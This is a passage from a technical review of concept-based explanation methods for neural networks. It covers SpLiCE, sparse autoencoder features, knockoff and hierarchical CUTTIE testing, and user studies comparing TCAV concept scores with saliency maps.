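even though c′, the part specific to the concept, has nothing to do with the prediction. With about 200 images, a marginal test would probably call any such word important. Subtracting m from the concept directions solves this problem.

### How SpLiCE selects words for an image

SpLiCE, which Teneggi and Sulam used to choose concepts for Imagenette, includes such a subtraction. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describe three steps:

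1. Collect the 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that occur most often in the captions of a large set of web images, leaving out near-duplicates.
2. Subtract the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average word vector from each word's vector. Rescale the results to length one.
3. Find weights w, none of them negative, that minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights). Here z is the image's embedding after step 2, and the columns of C are the word vectors.

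The penalty λ sets most weights to zero, which usually leaves 5 to 20 words per image. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most words, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite.

SpLiCE can give a word zero weight even when the image contains what the word describes, because another word may already account for it. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "striped" = (1, 0), "horse" = (0, 1) and "zebra" = (0.71, 0.71), and that an image's embedding equals the vector for "zebra". With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.2, SpLiCE gives "zebra" a weight of 0.8, since using it alone incurs a smaller penalty than combining "striped" and "horse". Both of those words get zero weight, although the image contains stripes.

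The selected words preserve most of the information needed for classification, but the embedding rebuilt from them is often no closer to the original than one built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to properties such as lighting and camera orientation, which they don't count as concepts. A classifier could still use such properties, as in the example of the camera's distance from the skin.

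SpLiCE can find concepts that nobody thought to list. It linked monarch butterflies in ImageNet to "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly pictures the researchers inspected contained purple flowers. This finding describes the pictures, so an analyst would still have to test whether a classifier's predictions depend on the flowers.

### Finding concepts inside the network

Other methods look for patterns in the network before anyone names a concept. ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts the pictures of a class into segments and groups segments with similar embeddings. CRAFT, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, breaks the activations of image crops into a few non-negative components. In both cases, a person then looks at examples and names each group or component.

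A sparse autoencoder learns its features from embeddings alone. Its encoder turns an embedding h into a longer list of feature values a, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

a = max(0, W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂a + b₂

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values), so only a few features are active for any one input. Each column of W₂ is a direction in embedding space and a candidate concept.

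*MEDCONCEPT* (Haque, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) named these candidates automatically for abdominal CT scans, giving each feature the medical term whose text vector had the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction. Every feature gets a name this way, even if its best match is poor. A medical language model then checked the names of the 25 most active features in each scan against the radiologist's report. The report supported a median of 30% to 35% of the names in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other. Radiologists often leave out normal or minor findings, so some unsupported names may be correct. Even so, when a feature named this way is tested, its name needs a separate check.

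### Error control for thousands of candidates

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) studied a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on a small language model. If none of the features mattered, testing each at α = 0.05 would give about 1,600 false positives. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features, recorded their activations on 4,096 film review sentences, and used knockoffs to control the false discovery rate. Knockoffs come from the same paper by Candès and colleagues that introduced the conditional randomization test.

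A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features, but the analyst generates it without looking at the outcome. Enkhbayar fitted a logistic regression for positive or negative sentiment to all the features and their copies, then computed

W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its copy|

For an unimportant feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest threshold t that satisfies

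(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and it selected 129 features. At most 11 features can therefore have had a W of −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the features were normally distributed, but the features are designed to be zero on many inputs, so the error guarantee is only approximate. Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because another feature duplicates it. The outcome was the human label for each sentence, so the selected features carry information about sentiment that the language model might not use.

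Even perfect error control wouldn't show which features are worth editing. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected features with importance tests corrected for multiple testing, then switched some of them off. In an example they chose after their main analysis, a language model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

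They prove that recorded activations and outputs aren't generally enough to determine the effect of an edit. Suppose h₂ is zero for every recorded prompt. The heads ŷ = h₁ and ŷ = h₁ + 5h₂ then give identical outputs on those prompts, but raising h₂ by 1 leaves the first output unchanged and adds 5 to the second. This problem was especially severe in their experiments because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, whose activations vary along at most ten directions.

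Someone with access to the network can compute its gradients instead. When removing a feature had any effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear regression on the feature's activation did so in 17% to 35%.

### Significance tests for single neurons

Some methods test whether a neuron responds to a concept without using the network's prediction. Kirill Bykov and colleagues (2023) compared a neuron's activations on inputs with and without the concept. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* points out that Bykov's team tested each neuron at α = 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests.

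Knauer and Rodner (2026) do correct for it in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. They examined TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, on emergency department records, using diagnostic codes as concepts. For each concept, they ranked all 2,304 neurons by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the concept. A neuron's "surprisal" for a concept is −log(share of neurons that rank at least as high), and its selectivity for that concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals over all C concepts. If associations are random, the p-value for a selectivity s is (1 − s)^(C−1).

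They applied a Bonferroni correction, multiplying the smaller of the surprisal and selectivity p-values by the number of tests, 2 × 2,304 × C. Even the top-ranked of 2,304 neurons has a surprisal p-value of 1/2,304, which the correction turns into 2C, so only selectivity can be significant.

The most salient and selective neuron-concept pair was significant in two of four prediction tasks. In one of them, a neuron in the last layer was associated with congenital malformations, with a selectivity of 0.73 and a corrected p-value of 0.000002. The p-value calculation assumes that neurons are independent of one another and that concepts are too. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that this ignores the structure of the network and of the diagnostic codes, so there is reason to be cautious about such a small p-value.

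### CUTTIE: testing groups before single units

CUTTIE, the procedure in *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, is designed for units that are strongly correlated. It controls the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of making even one false rejection among all the tests. This is stricter than controlling the false discovery rate. For a layer with M units, the steps are:

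1. Give each unit a score for every input.
2. On one sample, group the units into a tree. Units with strongly correlated scores join first, and the root contains the whole layer.
3. On a separate sample, test whether the outcome depends on the whole layer.
4. After each rejection, test the two smaller clusters inside the rejected one. For a cluster of |C| units, the null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of their scores given the scores of all other units in the layer.
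5. Multiply the cluster's p-value by M/|C|, and reject if the result is at most α. Go no further down a branch without a rejection.

The p-values come from the generalised covariance measure, the regression-based test described earlier. For a cluster, the test uses its largest standardised result over all units and outcomes. The table shows an invented example with eight units and α = 0.05.

| Cluster | p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value | Decision |
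|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units 1–8 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | reject |
| Units 1–4 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.008 | reject |
| Units 5–8 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | stop |
| Units 1–2 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 | reject |
| Units 3–4 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | stop |
| Unit 1 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.16 | stop |
| Unit 2 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.24 | stop |

The analyst can report that units 1 and 2 together carry information that the rest of the layer lacks, but cannot tell which of the two carries it.

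CUTTIE can't make a false rejection without rejecting at least one cluster whose null hypothesis is true and that isn't contained in a larger such cluster. These clusters don't overlap, so their sizes add up to at most M. Each has a probability of at most α|C|/M of being rejected, so the probability of rejecting any of them, and therefore the FWER, is at most α. This holds however strongly the tests depend on one another, but it requires valid p-values and a tree that the analyst fixed without using the test sample.

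### Activations or relevance scores

CUTTIE can score units by activation or by relevance. Activation measures how strongly a unit responds to the input. Relevance measures how much of the network's output went through the unit, and is computed with the method of Achtibat and colleagues, which passes the output back through the layers and gives each unit its share. A unit that the network ignores can have a high activation but has zero relevance.

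In the simulation, the researchers inserted 32 short patterns at random into artificial DNA sequences and built a network in which each of 32 units detects one pattern. They chose which patterns affect the outcome and which units the network uses.

| Units | Pattern affects the outcome | Network uses the unit | Detected with activations | Detected with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
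| 9–16 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 17–24 | no | yes | no | no |
| 25–32 | no | no | no | no |

Across 200 runs per setting, the FWER stayed close to 5% with both scores. With at least 2,000 sequences, CUTTIE detected nearly all the clusters it should have. Picking the units with the highest average scores included at least one wrong unit in almost every run and found only about half of the right ones. CUTTIE needed more data when the units detected their patterns less reliably.

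Units 17 to 24 act as shortcuts because the network relies on them even though they carry no information about the outcome. CUTTIE doesn't detect them because it tests for dependence on the measured outcome. To find shortcuts, an auditor would have to test for dependence on the network's prediction instead, an approach not tried in the paper.

The problem of the missing concept returned in one variation, where the patterns of units 21 to 24 had a correlation of 0.5 with those of units 9 to 12. Units 9 to 12 affect the outcome, but the network ignores them, so they have zero relevance and CUTTIE removes them before testing relevance scores. With 2,000 or more sequences, CUTTIE then selected the shortcuts, units 21 to 24, in their place. Each selection was a correct rejection of the null hypothesis as defined, although the patterns of units 21 to 24 had no effect on the outcome.

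### Results for zebrafish DNA

The researchers then applied CUTTIE to a network that takes stretches of 512 DNA letters and predicts how accessible each stretch is to regulatory proteins in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. They used relevance scores and 18,000 stretches, the 1,500 most specific to each cell type. They also used a second tree, which groups the cell types, to test which types a cluster of units helps the network distinguish.

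CUTTIE selected 112 of the network's 352 units, with an FWER of at most 2.5% over all five layers. Most selected units in the first layer were specific to one cell type, while those in layers two to four were often shared by several related types.

To interpret a unit, the researchers took the 500 DNA stretches in which it was most relevant to a cell type, mapped which letters contributed through that unit, and extracted recurring patterns. They compared these with 1,019 known binding patterns of regulatory proteins. Patterns from first-layer units matched those of GATA2 for endoderm, TFAP2E for neural crest and TP73 for epidermal cells, which all have known roles in those cell types. The network received no information about binding patterns during training, so these matches support the interpretation.

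The error control covers the selection of units but not their names. Some matches may be due to chance, since each pattern is matched to the best of 1,019 candidates. Comparing them with matches for the 240 unselected units would show whether selection made a difference, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. The 18,000 stretches also come from two chromosomes that the researchers had used to choose the final version of the network, so the test data were not fully independent of training.

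The paper suggests extending CUTTIE from units to directions in embedding space. CUTTIE could then test near-synonyms together, such as "stripes" and "striped pattern". Someone would still have to supply the directions, so CUTTIE would not find a concept that nobody had listed.

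## Do people learn more from concept results than from pixel maps?

Researchers test concepts instead of pixels because they expect people to understand concepts better, but experiments only partly support this. Concept scores helped participants reject a faulty network when they already knew which fault to look for. When they did not know, concept scores were little or no better than other kinds of explanation.

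### The experiment with captioned images

Kim and colleagues designed a task that let them estimate what a network relied on. They wrote a caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. At a noise level of 0%, every picture of a cab had the caption "cab", and at 30%, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures. They trained four networks at different noise levels, and each could learn to use the object, the caption or both.

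To find out whether the networks relied on the caption or the object, the researchers tested them on pictures without captions. A network that had relied on captions should lose accuracy. This test gives only an approximate ground truth, because a network that normally uses both could still do well on the object alone.

The TCAV scores followed this ground truth closely. For cabs, accuracy without captions was high, and the object had a higher TCAV score than the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the object's TCAV score both rose with the noise level.

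Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at saliency maps for the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment used two kinds of saliency map, and whenever one kind led people to the right answer, the other did not.

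The paper shows that people read these maps badly, but it doesn't show that they read concept scores better, because it describes no group that saw TCAV results. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) later wrote in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that participants were "almost always" right with TCAV scores, but they gave no figures. Even a perfect result would mean little, because a chart with one bar for the object and one for the caption already shows the answer. Adding up a saliency map's values inside and outside the caption would give pixel methods the same advantage.

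Other studies of pixel maps had mixed results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps gave people limited help in predicting a classifier's output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that maps helped users familiar with machine learning choose between models, but its sample was small. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw maps unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

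### Knowing what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared TCAV with pixel maps directly. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some classifiers were normal, while others relied on an artificial signal that the researchers had added to the training images of one class. The researchers told only one of two groups of participants about possible signals of this kind. The table shows the median ratings.

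| Explanation | Not told, normal classifier | Not told, faulty classifier | Told, normal classifier | Told, faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who saw TCAV scores and knew about the signals rejected the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only effective method, and only for people who knew what to look for. But among people with pixel maps, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty classifier than for the normal one, the same difference as with TCAV. TCAV may have made the informed participants more critical of both classifiers, rather than better at telling them apart.

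The researchers also compared the explanations without participants, using networks that estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand. Some of these networks relied on a hospital tag in the X-ray. TCAV detected this when "tag" was among the tested concepts. When it was not, the TCAV scores of the medical concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks, so an analyst would have had no warning. TCAV was also poor at detecting reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it. Pixel maps often highlighted the tag even for networks that ignored it.

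### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how well people cope with long lists of concepts. Their 125 participants looked at pictures of scenes and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts each one contained. A linear formula, fitted to imitate a classifier, turned the ticks into scores for four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as the participant's prediction of the classifier's output. Another group made predictions from example images.

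| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers chose pictures for which the correct ticks always led to the right class, so the wrong predictions in the concept groups came from people misjudging what was in the picture. The 4.8 percentage point advantage of 8 concepts over example images is too small to count as evidence, because its standard error was about 7 points if the four groups were equally large.

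When participants could choose how many concepts an explanation used, 82% wanted 8, 16 or 32 and 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. Teneggi and Sulam's audits are within that limit, with about 20 concepts, and reading a list of results is easier than checking each concept in a picture.

### The effect of the example images

The same paper shows that an explanation can depend heavily on the images used to define the concepts. Using the same scene classifier, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned directions for 32 concepts twice, once from each of two public photo collections, ADE20K and Pascal. Both sets of directions did well at separating images with a concept from images without it, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

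A simpler method, which predicts the classifier's output from concept labels, was just as unstable. Its main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. One likely reason is that the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but 0.5% of ADE20K images.

The low cosine similarity may overstate the problem for a statistical test, which uses concept scores rather than directions. The directions (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95) have a cosine similarity of 0.09. But if the embedding's three entries are uncorrelated and the first has ten times the standard deviation of the others, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.91. An analyst with two collections of examples can check how well the two sets of scores agree on the auditing data.

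### Do concepts help people make decisions?

Two recent studies gave people a concept bottleneck model as an assistant, which let them correct one of the model's concepts and see how its prediction changed. These concepts are part of the model, so the studies test whether people benefit from concepts in general, not whether they understand the results of an audit.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart. They were right 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw only the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could edit the concepts. Both concept groups did significantly better than people without help. The advantage of editable concepts over the answer alone became significant only after the researchers excluded the 30 of 86 participants who never edited anything.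 Excluding them makes the comparison less fair, since people who edit concepts may be more careful to begin with.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. With the more accurate of two models, players chose the right move 85% of the time without explanations and 91% with concept explanations. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78% and 81%. The p-value for the benefit of concept explanations was 0.042 in a one-sided test, which corresponds to about 0.08 in a two-sided test. The paper's abstract reports no significant gain in accuracy.

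In a second experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Six participants saw editable concepts, and the other six also saw saliency maps. The concepts-only group got 45 of 60 diagnoses right, and the group with maps got 49. Maps may be a useful addition to concepts, but a difference of four diagnoses could easily be due to chance.

### What doctors prefer

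In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five gastroenterologists what they thought of several kinds of explanation for a network that classifies images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. Three liked the Grad-CAM heatmaps, three liked the TCAV scores, and two liked heatmaps for individual concepts. All five had different overall preferences, and one didn't want any explanations during a procedure. Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for clinical use but can help developers.

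The study did not measure how well the doctors understood the network, and another of its results shows why that matters. The TCAV scores indicated that polyps influenced the network and medical instruments did not, as the doctors expected. But when the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% on abnormal images and rose from 95% to 97% on normal ones. The network apparently treats an instrument as a sign that the image is normal, although the pasting itself may have had some effect. A doctor relying on the TCAV chart would have missed this, even though the concept heatmaps, which fewer doctors liked, did point to instruments.

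### Maps that locate concepts

These heatmaps came from the method of Achtibat and colleagues. In their own user study, 125 people, 25 per method, judged whether a black border around a picture had influenced a prediction. People were right most often with the concept heatmaps, while integrated gradients, one of the pixel methods, helped little. Yet participants rated the fine-grained pixel maps, including those from integrated gradients, as the clearest. So asking people which explanation is clearest is a poor way to find out which one informs them best.

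*ConEx* makes such maps for named concepts in convolutional networks, which represent an image as a stack of grids:

1. A language model suggests visible attributes for a class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model finds them in images. ConEx drops attributes that are rare or cover too little of the object.
2. ConEx computes a concept direction from image segments with and without the attribute, then averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel.
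3. In each grid cell, it multiplies the activations by these weights and adds them up. After setting negative sums to zero and rescaling, the result shows where the concept is.
4. It multiplies this map by the relevance of each cell to the class, so that only places where the concept is present and relevant stand out.
5. It blanks out the concept's region in the image and measures the relative drop in the class's probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives the concept a weight of 0.25. The final map is the weighted sum of the concept maps.

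The last step removes everything in the region, not just the named property. Blanking out a yellow beak removes its shape as well as its colour, so the weight doesn't show that yellow matters. The size and the spikes of a lung nodule would get similar weights for the same reason. Locating a concept helps check that its direction responds to the right part of the image, but separating two properties of the same part requires a test on their scores or an edit that changes only one of them.

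In a user study, 58 people saw a highlighted concept and tried to match it to one of five candidates. They succeeded 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two other methods that discover concepts automatically. This suggests that people can recognise the concepts. It doesn't show that they learn more from them than from pixel maps, because the study didn't include pixel maps or test whether participants understood what the network relied on.

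### Can people interpret error rates and ranks?

Teneggi and Sulam left user studies to future work, so they have no user data to support their argument that Grad-CAM can mislead users in the digit-counting task. None of the experiments described above had people interpret a false discovery rate or a ranking of concepts by importance.

The second part of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues comes closest. Participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would correctly predict the classifier's output, and chose the explanation they preferred. Some wanted the most accurate one, while others thought the gain beyond 16 concepts was too small to justify the extra length. People without much technical knowledge can apparently weigh accuracy against simplicity. But a false discovery rate is harder to understand because it is an average over many audits.

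Researchers could study this with networks in which they had planted shortcuts, as Adebayo and colleagues did. They could show participants a ranked list of ten concepts selected at a false discovery rate of 10%. They could then ask how many of the concepts are likely to be wrong, and whether the prediction would change if someone removed the grass from a picture. A second group could see the same list without the error rate, which would show whether knowing the rate affects what people conclude.
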